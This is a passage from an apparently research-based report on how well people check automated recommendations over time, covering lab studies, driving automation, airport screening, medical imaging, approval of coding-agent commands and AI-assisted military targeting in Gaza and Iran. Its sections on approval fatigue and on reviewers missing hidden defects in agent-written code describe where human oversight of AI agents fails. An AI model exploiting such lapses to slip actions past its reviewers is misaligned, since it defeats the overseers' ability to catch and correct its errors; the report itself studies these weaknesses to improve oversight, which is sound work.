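By auditing these logs, a commander could find operators who don't open the evidence. Operators who open it without taking it in are much harder to find, because their logs are normal when the nomination is correct. They don't slow down when a nomination is wrong, but the commander can notice this only by knowing which nominations are wrong. Planted errors would provide some known cases.

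Logs are even less informative when the operator is judging a picture of a possible tank. The evidence is already on the screen, so the operator doesn't need to click to see it, and the only sign of checking in the log is the time taken to decide. Eye tracking would help to show who hadn't looked, but it wouldn't reliably show who had taken in what they saw. In a simulator study cited by Manzey and colleagues, pilots looked at the indicator for the autopilot's current mode and still made mistakes about it.

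In signal detection terms, not looking and looking without taking in the information are both lapses, at least when the operator misses the decisive evidence. Discounting is closer to a strict criterion, because the operator sees evidence of an error but requires more. Ten of the 11 errors in the larger experiment would therefore be lapses. Since the readings plainly contradicted the wrong diagnosis, this result also supports using blatant planted errors to test attention.

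Software could force operators to open every item of evidence before they confirm, but some might click through without reading. Requiring them to enter one fact from the evidence, such as the direction a vehicle's gun is pointing, would make skipping the evidence harder. These experiments didn't test either measure, and both would take time that an operator with a long queue may not have.

### Practice with failures

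If seeing an aid fail makes people more careful, instructors could show them failures during training. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, tried this in 2008 with 24 engineering students, one of whom they later excluded for not following the instructions. All the students learned that the aid could fail and that they should check it. Half of them saw it work correctly throughout training. For the other half, it failed to report two of the ten training faults, and an experimenter made sure afterwards that they knew.

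All the students then worked with the aid for 100 minutes. It reported the first nine faults correctly and missed the tenth. Of the students who had only heard a warning, 80% overlooked that fault, compared with 18% of those who had seen failures in training. When the aid missed another fault later, 22% of the warned students and 18% of the others overlooked it. Experiencing a single real failure seems to have brought the warned students close to the others' rate, which the explicit warning had not done.

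The benefit applied only to missed faults. For the last fault, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. Those who had seen missed faults in training watched the system more closely when the aid was silent, but did not check its diagnoses more carefully. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with the opposite result, in which wrong diagnoses in training made people check later diagnoses more thoroughly but not watch more closely for faults the aid had missed.

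Training for target confirmation would therefore need to include every important kind of mistake the software makes. An operator who has practised on trucks labelled as tanks might still be careless about a file that combines the phone records of two men with the same name. Caution may sometimes spread from one kind of mistake to another, but it would be unwise to count on this. Bahner and colleagues mention a 1996 study by Muir and Moray in which distrust spread between a system's functions, and Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju found that beliefs about an AI partly carried over from one task to another.

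The 74% figure is also surprisingly high compared with results from very similar simulations. The share of students who followed a first wrong diagnosis was 27% after five correct ones, 74% after 11, 43% after 18 and 14% after 20, so errors didn't rise steadily with the length of the run. Differences in training, in the faults or in how thoroughly students checked probably mattered more. Bahner and colleagues' students opened only 60% of the relevant evidence on average. Those who later caught the wrong diagnosis had been opening 89%, and those who followed it 49%, so in that experiment a commander could have predicted from the logs roughly who was at risk of following it.

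Failures don't always make people depend less on software. Gawron describes experiments by Victor Riley in which students sorted characters into letters and numbers and could hand the task to a program. The share who used the program didn't fall after it failed, but it had little room to fall, since only 35% used it under normal conditions and 50% when they were busy. In a follow-up with pilots, a third kept using the program the whole time it was failing.

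Findings also differ on when a failure damages trust most. *How Can I Trust You?*, a study of automated driving, reports that one earlier experiment found late failures reduced trust more than early ones and another found the reverse, possibly because they measured trust differently. In a study by Reichenbach and colleagues, students lost less trust after a second failure than after the first. For an instructor, a failure's effect on checking is probably more important than its effect on trust.

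Some people may need this training more than others. Gawron describes a 2001 study by Prinzel and colleagues in which 40 students watched an automated system for failures while doing two other tasks. Students who scored high on a questionnaire about their readiness to rely on automation did worse at the monitoring and tended to report being easily bored (a correlation of about 0.6). If people who are easily bored also tend to trust machines too much, they would be particularly unsuited to long, quiet watches with good software.

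### Overruling a good aid

Other research points to the opposite problem, that people reject too much correct advice. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* draws on a 2025 paper by Rieger, Onnasch, Roesler and Manzey (Onnasch and Manzey also worked on the Berlin experiments) about why highly reliable decision aids often lead to suboptimal performance. When an aid is more accurate than a person, the person usually does better with it than alone, but worse than the aid alone. According to the essay, this may be because people want to contribute, underestimate how good the aid is, and trust human judgement more than a machine's.

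People often seem to make poor use of an aid's advice. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Rieger and colleagues, 2025) discusses 74 studies in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. *Leaving money on the table* (2025) reports an experiment in which 127 people fell furthest short of the best possible use of an aid's advice when the aid was most reliable. In *The effect of known decision support reliability on outcome quality*, Starke and Baber had 36 people look for financial fraud with an aid that highlighted important sources of information. Only those who knew that the aid was 100% reliable followed it systematically. Those who were told that it was 90% reliable did not.

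*Decision-making efficiency with aided information* discusses one explanation, which is that people expect automation to be perfect. They then weigh its mistakes heavily and end up underestimating its reliability. This fits the evidence that a failure affects trust more than a success does.

These findings seem to contradict the Berlin experiments, but the tasks were different. Someone comparing two faces or looking at a scan can quickly form an opinion from what they see, and may then weigh it against the aid's advice. The Berlin students had to do some work before they could form an opinion. If this difference explains the results, an operator looking at a picture of a possible tank may be prone to rejecting correct nominations, while one given a long file may be prone to accepting wrong ones. No experiment described here compared the two kinds of task directly.

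An operator who does worse than the software alone hasn't necessarily failed. The baseline operator in the earlier example was much less accurate overall than the software, but stopped 25 of the 30 wrong attacks it would have allowed. Research on reliable aids shows that people don't always come to accept every recommendation, but whether they reject too many depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is.

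### Gradual drift or no experience of failure?

The laboratory evidence fits a lack of experience with failure better than it fits gradual drift. People often checked too little from early on, and a single failure could quickly change that. A run of 20 correct diagnoses had no detectable effect compared with a run of five, and students kept opening nearly all the evidence they needed. However, trust ratings rose and students opened less of the optional evidence over time, so some elements of drift were present.

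The Berlin experiments don't rule out drift over weeks, because nobody in them worked with the aid for longer than a few hours. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that such effects usually develop over months and years in the real world. Bailey and Scerbo (2007) went a little further by testing whether people monitoring simulated aircraft displays would detect a single failure over three sessions, though that is still a short time compared with a deployment. Bahner and colleagues cite this work as evidence that complacency is persistent and difficult to avoid.

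The two explanations predict different things for real operators. If the main problem is never having seen a failure, the riskiest time is the beginning, and operators should become more careful once they have met a few errors. This would happen quickly if they noticed every error. With 3% of nominations wrong, the chance that the first 100 contain no errors is about 5%. An operator who notices only one error in ten has a 74% chance of noticing none in the first 100 nominations and a 30% chance of noticing none in the first 400, roughly a full watch.

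More accurate software would prolong this risky period. If one nomination in 1,000 is wrong, even an operator who notices every error has a 67% chance of seeing none in a 400-nomination watch.

If drift is the main problem, operators should get worse as correct nominations accumulate, and the benefit of an early failure should fade. In Reichenbach and colleagues' study, among students who had seen an early failure, none of 22 followed the final wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and two of 22 did after 20. The benefit may have started to fade, but a difference of two people could easily be chance.

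The two processes could reinforce each other. An operator who checks less notices fewer errors, so their experience becomes more like that of someone who has never seen the software fail. Showing operators real examples of each kind of error before their first watch makes sense under either explanation. If drift matters too, they will also need reminders. How often they need them depends on how quickly the effect of a failure wears off, and Reichenbach and colleagues followed their students for only about two hours after the first failure.

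## Evidence from driving, airport screening, medicine and software agents

Drivers of partly automated cars, airport screeners, radiologists and programmers all have to catch rare dangers or errors. None of them confirms targets, but researchers have followed some of them for weeks or months, and their records show what happens to scrutiny outside a two-hour experiment. The results differ a lot from one field to another.

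### Missed hazards in a 40-minute drive

A partly automated car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches for dangers that the software can't handle. Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018), in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, had people watch for hazards in a simulated car of this kind for 40 minutes. The share of hazards they detected fell steeply during the drive, and they took longer to react.

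Rice University's *warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (2019) summarises a later study in which the same researchers tested 60 licensed drivers. The car drove itself along a straight, foggy road past junctions. Another car waited at each junction, and about one in 19 stuck out dangerously into the lane. Drivers had to press a button when they saw a car sticking out. Junctions came every two seconds for half the drivers and every four seconds for the others, and each waiting car was visible for a third of a second.

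In the first ten minutes, even the best group detected only about 88% of the dangerous cars. Accuracy then fell by 7% to 21% over the drive, mostly between the first and second ten minutes, much as in Mackworth's clock test. False alarms also fell, so part of the change was a stricter criterion. Probability matching may explain some of that shift, because one car in ten was dangerous in the practice drive. Sensitivity fell too, but the researchers didn't test whether lapses explained this.

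The driving task differs greatly from confirming a nomination, because the hazards vanished almost at once and safe cars needed no response. Most of the drivers were also students earning course credit. Still, the experiment shows that vigilance can decline even when people watch a fairly realistic moving scene.

In *Vigilance Decrement During On-Road Partially Automated Driving Across Four Systems*, Biondi, McDonnell and colleagues gave drivers a separate detection task on real roads in a Tesla, a Cadillac, a Volvo and a Nissan. According to the *Preface to the Special Issue on Assessment and Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring*, vigilance declined more with the automation on than in manual driving, and the size of the decline varied considerably between cars. In *Supervision of a self-driving vehicle unmasks latent sleepiness*, people who had slept as usual felt sleepier, reacted more slowly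 and had more attentional failures when supervising a self-driving car than when driving.

McWilliams and Ward (2021), in *Underload on the Road*, link such declines to having too little to do, as the Florida students did. But Cabrall and colleagues (2016) found little overlap between the tasks in studies of driving vigilance and those that produced the classic decrement, so the same term may refer to somewhat different things in the two bodies of research.

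### A month with a car that steers itself

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded US research body, followed drivers for much longer. It worked with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AgeLab to lend 29 Boston-area volunteers a Volvo S90 for four weeks each. The car had Pilot Assist, which keeps it in its lane and at a safe distance from the car ahead but requires the driver to stay attentive. Cameras filmed the drivers, and analysts recorded when they were eating, grooming, using a phone or otherwise busy with their hands and eyes.

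Volvo dealers updated the software twice during the project, so *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) analysed the drivers in three groups. The table shows the percentage of highway driving time they spent distracted.

| Group | By hand, weeks 1–2 | By hand, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 16.8% | 5.7% | 18.8% |
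| B (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 9.6% | 7.4% | 24.7% |
| C (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 18.7% | 31.8% | 33.7% |

Groups A and B look like a clear example of trust drift. They were unusually careful with Pilot Assist at first, and their distraction then more than tripled. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) had already reported a similar result for the ten drivers in group A, so the two reports aren't independent. After a correction to the data, the 2020 report found that those drivers were 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel after a month.

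The details make the tripling less impressive. By the end of the month, group A was only slightly more distracted with Pilot Assist than without it, so the drivers may mainly have lost their initial caution. There was also very little footage. In weeks 3 and 4, group A's ten drivers used Pilot Assist for a total of one hour, and group B's for 36 minutes. Group B's drivers were distracted for about nine minutes in total, nearly all of it spent on eating, grooming and similar activities, so a few long meals could account for it. The increase in overall distraction was statistically significant in group B but not in group A.

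Group C seems to show no drift, because its drivers were distracted about a third of the time from the start. But they averaged two hours each with Pilot Assist in the first two weeks, while group A's drivers averaged about 16 minutes each in the whole month. If trust grows with use, group C could have finished drifting before the halfway point, where the researchers divided the data. This explanation is only a guess, because group C also had different software, did more highway driving and received training that stressed the system's benefits. Still, the comparison suggests that a long test of operators who confirm targets should track the number of nominations they have seen as well as the number of weeks.

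None of this measures a catch rate. Distraction is closer to a lack of verification, and a driver who is eating may still look up in time.

Another IIHS project followed 14 people who were new to partial automation as they drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. When the steering wheel detected no pressure from the driver's hands, the car showed a reminder. If the driver didn't respond, the car sounded alarms and eventually switched the automation off for the rest of the trip. According to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), the rate of first reminders rose by 26% between the first and fourth weeks, while the rate at which they escalated fell by 64%. Drivers also looked away and did other things more often around the time of the reminders.

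The drivers had learned to satisfy the sensor with a quick nudge of the wheel. Part of the rise in reminders may mean little, since drivers had a hand on the wheel in about half the cases. Operators confirming targets could similarly learn to click without paying attention if their software requires a click as proof of attention.

### Airport screeners and the 20-minute limit

Airport screening is closer to target confirmation because every item needs a decision. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* describes how screeners inspect an X-ray image of each bag and decide whether it is harmless or needs a further search. Forbidden items are rare and can look very different in an X-ray than in reality, so screeners need a lot of training, and international rules require them to keep it up.

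Evidence from people doing their real jobs is scarce. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (2024) counts 608 studies of the vigilance decrement in a medical database, but only four earlier ones that investigated it in real work. The first, a brief report on radar operators, found that detection fell after 30 minutes among those looking for submarines and after 45 minutes among those looking for aircraft. It omits the number of operators and gives little detail about the method. The second found no decline among 16 radar operators, and appears to be the North American air defence study in which detection fell only on the midnight shift.

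The third study took place at an international airport over four months. European rules require screeners to stop or change tasks after 20 minutes. The researchers let 22 screeners continue for up to 60 minutes, with breaks when they wanted them, while 19 others kept to the usual limit. They measured detection by inserting fictional threats into the X-ray images. Detection did not decline during the long sessions when the workload was light or average. When it was heavy, the screeners sped up and detected fewer threats as time went on. The researchers recommended considering sessions of 30 or 40 minutes.

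Screeners who can stop when they like will tend to leave when they feel tired, so those still working after 50 minutes may be the ones who feel fine. A commander could make use of this by letting operators decide when they need a break, but the result doesn't show what would happen to someone who has to stay for the full hour.

Screening research also offers a way to measure how thoroughly people check an image. Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, covered each simulated X-ray image and let participants uncover parts of it with the mouse, so they could record how much of the image each person had looked at before deciding. A similar test with aerial photographs would show whether operators look at less of each picture after weeks with good software, although the method slows people down and changes how they search.

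### Mammogram readers who improved during a session

The fourth study was a trial in British breast cancer screening, where two readers examine each woman's mammograms, usually in batches of a few dozen women. If both readers go through a batch in the same order, they will be most tired for the same women. The researchers therefore had the second reader work in reverse for a random half of the batches. The trial included about 1.2 million women at 46 centres. Readers detected cancer in 0.88% of women with the reversed order and 0.87% with the usual one, a difference that chance easily explains.

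The trial was a weak test of whether readers tire. Suppose each reader catches 84% of cancers in the first half of a batch and 76% in the second, and the two readers miss cancers independently. If they read in the same order, both miss 2.6% of the cancers in the first half (0.16 × 0.16) and 5.8% in the second (0.24 × 0.24), or 4.2% on average. If they read in opposite orders, every case gets one fresh reader and one tired one, and both miss 3.8% (0.16 × 0.24). Reversing the order would catch about three more cancers in every thousand. With roughly 5,000 cancers in each arm of the trial, that is about 17 more cancers, far too few to notice.

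The 2024 analysis is much more informative because it follows individual readers through their sessions. It covers 360 readers and more than a million women, and found no vigilance decrement. As a session went on, readers worked faster and raised fewer false alarms, with no significant change in the share of cancers they detected. In signal detection terms, this looks like a rise in sensitivity and a slightly stricter criterion.

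This study is the best evidence against assuming that Mackworth's curve applies to experts at work. Cancer is rarer among these women than errors are in most of the examples so far, the readers had to decide about every case, and there were far more cases than in any laboratory study. Readers may even need the first few cases to settle in.

The conditions were also favourable. Mammogram readers are highly trained, set their own pace, and can keep an image on the screen for as long as they need. A batch is short compared with a military shift. Readers find out about many of their false alarms, because the women they call back have further tests. They search the images themselves, with no recommendation to accept or reject, so the study can't show whether people check an aid less as they come to trust it.

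### Doctors who stop searching for themselves

A 2025 study of colonoscopy compared doctors' performance before and after they began using AI. In a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, report that doctors working without AI found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations before their hospitals introduced AI assistance and in 22.4% afterwards. The 2025 study was observational, so a change in patients or effort could also have contributed.

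The result raises the possibility that people who rely on software lose some of their own skill, but it doesn't show whether the doctors accepted more of the AI's wrong suggestions over time. Losing skill lowers sensitivity, so unlike trust drift, it makes an operator miss errors even when looking hard. If the baseline operator's catch rate fell in the same proportion as the doctors' detection rate, it would drop from 84% to 66%.

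An operator who used to search drone video and now only confirms what the software finds could lose the skill of searching. Practice might restore it, but a night's sleep or a reminder that the software makes mistakes wouldn't. Gan and Gan cite a study of 126 airline pilots in which recent flying was a better predictor than total experience of how well they could land by hand. US rules require nuclear reactor operators to work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts a quarter to keep their active status.

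### Approving what a coding agent does

Programmers are now among the people who approve machine recommendations most often. Claude Code, a program from the AI company Anthropic, writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. Until August 2026 it asked for permission by default before each action, so every request resembled a target nomination. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

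Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

This is the closest match to target confirmation in any of these fields, and the decline is steep. The cause is less clear, because tiredness, trust and habit could all have grown with the number of requests. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Testers who clicked quickly may also have been more likely to reach 50 requests. The testers weren't working on their own code and had little to lose.

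Anthropic doesn't give the testers' false rejection rate, but users in ordinary work reject about 3% of requests. If the testers rejected harmless commands at that rate, the formulas give a d′ of about 0.8 and a c of about 1.5. Most of the testers probably didn't read the dangerous command, in which case the misses were lapses, or read it and didn't care because it was a test. Taken literally, the d′ would instead mean that professionals could barely distinguish a clearly dangerous command from a routine one, which is less likely.

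The company also ran the same commands through an automatic check, which blocked 937 of the 1,053. The testers had caught six of the 116 that the check let through, or 5%, compared with 15% of those it blocked. People were therefore least useful on the commands that the software missed. The face recognition experiment had a similar result.

Anthropic used these results to justify replacing most of the requests with the automatic check, so it had an interest in showing that people do badly. But it also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for whole tasks, which suggests that they don't approve everything out of habit. Some of them probably just want something different, so the figure doesn't measure how often users catch errors. It still suggests that people read proposals more carefully when they come less often and matter more to them.

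### Do experienced users supervise less, or differently?

Earlier data from the same program show how supervision changes over months. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions let the program act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the program more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among users with around ten sessions.

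Anthropic suggests that experienced users supervise differently, letting the program work and stepping in when something goes wrong instead of approving every step. If so, a fall in approvals could look like trust drift when people are focusing their attention where it is most useful.

The increase in interruptions is weaker support for this than it seems. Users who approve each step can object by refusing a request. Without those requests, they object mainly by interrupting, so interruptions would rise even if users objected no more often. Many interruptions also have nothing to do with catching mistakes. In a sample of 500,000, users were supplying missing context or a correction in 32% of cases, while in 17% the program was slow, stuck or doing too much. Also, people who stay for 750 sessions probably liked the program from the start.

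A better test is whether experienced users catch more errors. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the automatic tests in two, and passed the tests in the other two but contained a hidden defect. One billing program, for example, ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions.

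People who often used coding agents fixed no more of the hidden defects than people who rarely did. This counts against the idea that practice in supervising an agent is enough to make someone good at it, but it doesn't show that experienced users were worse. Programming skill did make a difference. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, write that one reason experience may not help is that experienced developers use shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct once it passes its tests. A developer who assumed this would miss the hidden defects.

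Participants' confidence was also unreliable. They rated it 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the cases where they missed a hidden defect. Those who fixed a defect spent nearly twice as long on the task, partly because fixing it takes time.

After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants how they had done. The share of hidden defects that participants fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but more of their checks exposed the defect, and they more often understood what they saw. Practice could explain some of the improvement, because the study had no control group without this feedback.

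The experiment also gives a first hint of how long the effect of a failure lasts. People fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when they had done one task with correct code in between. Dissanayake and colleagues think the alertness may wear off quickly, but stress that only six people were in the second situation. Their explanation is also doubtful because people fixed 39% of the hidden defects that came before the visible failure in a round. If the extra alertness had simply worn off, they should have returned to roughly that level, not dropped to 9%.

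Experienced users may well supervise differently, but there is little sign that they catch more errors as a result. Their method also depends on being able to step in later. In Anthropic's data, only about 0.8% of the actions that agents took through its public service appeared irreversible, but a strike cannot be undone. An experienced targeting operator could still skim the obvious nominations and spend longer on the doubtful ones, but this would work only if the dangerous errors looked doubtful.

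### Where detection holds up

The table compares the studies that measured detection directly.

| Setting | Who sets the pace | Feedback on mistakes | How common the errors or dangers were | Change in detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated automated drive, 40 minutes | The simulator | Only in practice | 5% of cars | Fell |
| Airport screening, up to 60 minutes | The screener, except when it's busy | Usually immediate for inserted threats | Rare | Steady, but fell under a heavy workload |
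| Mammograms, one session | The reader | Delayed and incomplete | Under 1% of women | Steady, with fewer false alarms |
| Approving an agent's commands, one session | The tester | None reported | One command per session | Lower after 50 requests |
| Checking an agent's code, six tasks | The programmer | After three tasks | Hidden defects in a third of tasks | Rose after feedback |

The rarity of errors doesn't explain the pattern, because cancer was rarer than the hazards in the simulated drive, yet only the drivers' detection fell. Control over the pace seems more important. The airport study is the best evidence for this, because the same screeners did well until the workload became heavy. But control over the pace isn't enough to prevent mistakes, since the testers who approved dangerous commands could have taken as long as they liked.

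Expertise probably helps too. The screeners and mammogram readers had trained for exactly the judgement they were making, while the drivers had four minutes of practice. But the testers were also professionals. Breaks are harder to assess because they came with other advantages. The screeners could stop when they wanted, and the mammogram readers worked in short batches.

People in the screening and mammogram studies did the searching themselves, and their detection held up. That is reassuring about the vigilance decrement, but it is almost no evidence about trust drift, because they weren't deciding whether to accept a machine's recommendation. Among the people who did check a machine's work, the testers got no reported feedback and did very badly, while the programmers saw their results and improved. An operator who confirms targets from a growing queue and never learns what each strike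 hit is more like the testers.

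## What is known about target approval in recent wars

Public accounts of the wars in Gaza and Iran describe people approving targets with the help of software. Most of this evidence comes from anonymous officers and officials, and the Israeli military disputes what some of them say.

### Lavender in Gaza

The most detailed account is +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation published with the Israeli outlet Local Call. Six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war and used AI to generate targets described a program called Lavender. It scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant, and a high enough score made someone a potential target. Four of the officers said it marked about 37,000 people.

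At first Lavender was only an auxiliary tool. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred of its selections by hand and found that 90% were correctly linked to Hamas. The officers said the army then let them adopt its lists without examining the raw intelligence or asking why the software had picked someone.

From then on, they said, the only compulsory check on an alleged junior militant's identity was confirming that the target was a man, because the armed groups have no women in their military wings. A senior officer whom the article calls B. could do this by listening to a voice. He spent about 20 seconds on each target and approved dozens a day. Commentators often repeat the 20-second figure, but it seems to come from him alone. An assessment of expected civilian deaths followed, although two officers said the army allowed up to 15 or 20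 for each junior militant.

The Israeli military (IDF) rejects much of this in a statement the Guardian published in full as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). The IDF describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it may attack, and denies using AI to predict whether someone is a terrorist. It also says its directives require analysts to examine each target independently.

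The denial about prediction is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture that +972 Magazine obtained on video. In the lecture, the head of the AI centre at an Israeli intelligence unit described a system that found "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. His team ranked the results and chose a threshold. He also stressed that people made the final decisions.

The statement about directives is harder to judge because it describes the rules, while the officers describe what they did. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) treats the two accounts as at least partly compatible, but they can't both be right about whether the army allowed officers to skip the independent examination.

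### What the 90% and the 20 seconds mean

The 90% figure measures the software's accuracy, not how well people reviewed its selections. If the sample contained 300 people, the margin of error would be only about three and a half percentage points either way. A bigger problem is that the threshold for selecting targets may have changed. B. said that officers lowered it on days with too few targets, which added police and civil defence workers to the targets. These additional selections were probably wrong more often, so accuracy may have been below 90% on those days.

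Even if accuracy stayed at 90%, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people marked would have had no link to Hamas's military wing. The article doesn't include the number of them the army attacked.

A check of the target's sex can catch a wrong nomination only if the person is a woman, so it would miss every wrongly marked man, however alert the officer was. B. said most of the mistakes arose when a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or another man. In those cases, a male voice on the phone would have seemed to confirm the nomination.

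The vigilance decrement is therefore an unlikely explanation for those mistakes, because an officer in the first minute of a watch would have missed them too. The check also does not seem to have filled B.'s day, since 60 approvals at 20 seconds each take only 20 minutes.

### Trust drift or an order from above

Part of B.'s account does sound like trust drift. He said that officers did checks at first but came to rely on the software once they saw it was right most of the time. He also trusted a statistical mechanism more than he trusted a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. But the officers also described an army-wide permission, which could have reduced checking even among people who didn't trust the software.

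| | If trust drift was the cause | If policy was the cause | What the officers said |
|---|---|---|---|
| When checking falls | Gradually, with experience | Soon after the order | The army gave permission after the sample check |
| Who checks less | Some people more than others | Everyone whom the order covers | The permission applied generally to junior targets |
| What people believe about errors | They may think errors are rarer than they are | They may know the true rate | They knew of an error rate of about 10% |
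| What could restore checking | Showing people the software's errors | Changing the order | Not discussed |

The testimony fits a policy of accepting errors better than it fits vigilance decrement or trust drift. The officers knew the software made mistakes, and one defended accepting them because checking every junior target would have taken too much time.

The earlier rule for when a check is worthwhile shows how little weight this gives to an error. Suppose that 10% of nominations are wrong and a full examination finds 80% of those errors. Skipping the examination then makes sense only if a wrong attack counts for less than the work of 12.5 examinations. Even if each examination took an analyst a full day, that would be less than 12.5 days of one analyst's work. Commanders could also count the attacks they would miss through delay as a reason not to check. That would still be a judgement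 about what matters, which more rest or training for the officers would not change.

The two causes could also have worked together. A run of apparent successes may have made commanders more willing to relax the rules. Officers who no longer checked would then have found fewer mistakes, so trust could have grown without feedback.

The dates the officers gave don't show how much time there was for trust to build up. One said that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two at the start of the war. Another said that a few weeks later, when ground troops entered Gaza, the army extended its tracking to everyone Lavender had marked. Records of how long officers spent on each target before and after the permission would help, but the IDF hasn't published any.

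### A thousand targets in a day

The US and Israel began attacking Iran on 28 February 2026. According to *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026), US forces struck 1,000 targets on the first day in a barrage that Maven made possible.

Reports differ on what the AI contributed. The Decoder writes that Anthropic's language model Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets that day. The New York Times (2026) reports that Claude doesn't directly create targets, but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. The difference matters because an operator who receives a point of interest still has to decide whether it is a target, while one who receives a suggested target may only have to agree.

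A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds. This average can't be read as the time anyone had for a decision, because several people could have worked at once and planners may have prepared many of the targets before the war. Craig Jones, who studies the role of military lawyers, told Fortune (2026) that strikes at this scale and speed would have been impossible or almost impossible without AI. This is an outside expert's inference and doesn't measure how long people spent on each target.

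Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, confirmed in March that his forces were using AI to sift large amounts of data in seconds. In The Truth International's *US confirms AI tools used in Iran war*, he says that humans always make the final decision on targets.

The software's reliability may also have varied during the war. In the older Pentagon tests, Maven's accuracy at recognising objects fell from 60% to below 30% in conditions such as bad weather, according to Air Force Times. Operators who had come to trust it on clear days could therefore have trusted it too much on cloudy ones. Nobody has published evidence that this happened in Iran.

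### The strike on the Minab school

On the first morning of the war, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died, while The Decoder gives an estimate of 120 children.

A preliminary Pentagon inquiry found the US at fault, US officials told reporters anonymously in March. The Washington Post (2026) describes outdated targeting data as a possible cause. Egypt Independent reports that the military believed the site was a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard.

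Later accounts explain how the old information could have remained in use. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, says an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but others missed the note and the military's systems didn't share information properly. Three sources told CNN that officials had also ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays their account that the warnings were built into the Pentagon's target-development platform and that officials bypassed them for "expediency".

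AI's role in the strike is still unclear. The New York Times reports that investigators examined whether AI models, data-crunching programs or other technical means of gathering intelligence were to blame. Old data could have misled people with or without AI, and the public accounts don't establish that software nominated the school. Keating calls outdated data in Maven the likely cause, but the officials' statements don't support so strong a claim about the software.

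No official or other source with access blames an operator for being tired or trusting the software too much. Trust built up over weeks of combat can't explain a strike on the first day, although some staff may have used Maven for years before that. A decision to bypass warnings for expediency sounds more like the policy the Israeli officers described than a lapse of attention.

The strike also shows why careful checking may not be enough. If the file described a naval base and the analyst's correction was in another system, rereading the file wouldn't have revealed the mistake. The warnings to re-verify might have helped more than a longer look at the same information.

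The Pentagon has been slow to publish its own findings. Investigators sent their findings to Central Command in April, and in May Cooper told lawmakers that the full inquiry was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the inquiry's report had been almost finished for months. Advisers to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had told staff that it would not be released until after the elections on 3 November at the earliest. On 17 November, Amann and Dannenbaum (2026) used the available evidence to assess whether the strike had broken the laws of war in *The U.S. Strike on Minab's Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School*.

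Central Command has tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. Keating reports that Palantir, which makes Maven, has upgraded the system to recheck the underlying intelligence before making a recommendation. The extra review could remove some errors before an operator sees them, but it could also make operators more inclined to assume that the remaining nominations are sound.

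### A false report about a Chinese ship

A second AI-related mistake came to light in September, when CNN published Lillis and Cohen's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026). That spring, a report had circulated across the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. US forces prepared to intercept the ship, and two sources said that military planes were already in the air.

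US commanders called off an operation to board a Chinese ship after officials found that an analyst's AI chatbot had misidentified the ship's cargo, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). One of CNN's four anonymous sources called the intelligence report "entirely false" and said it had almost started a war. Central Command didn't immediately comment.

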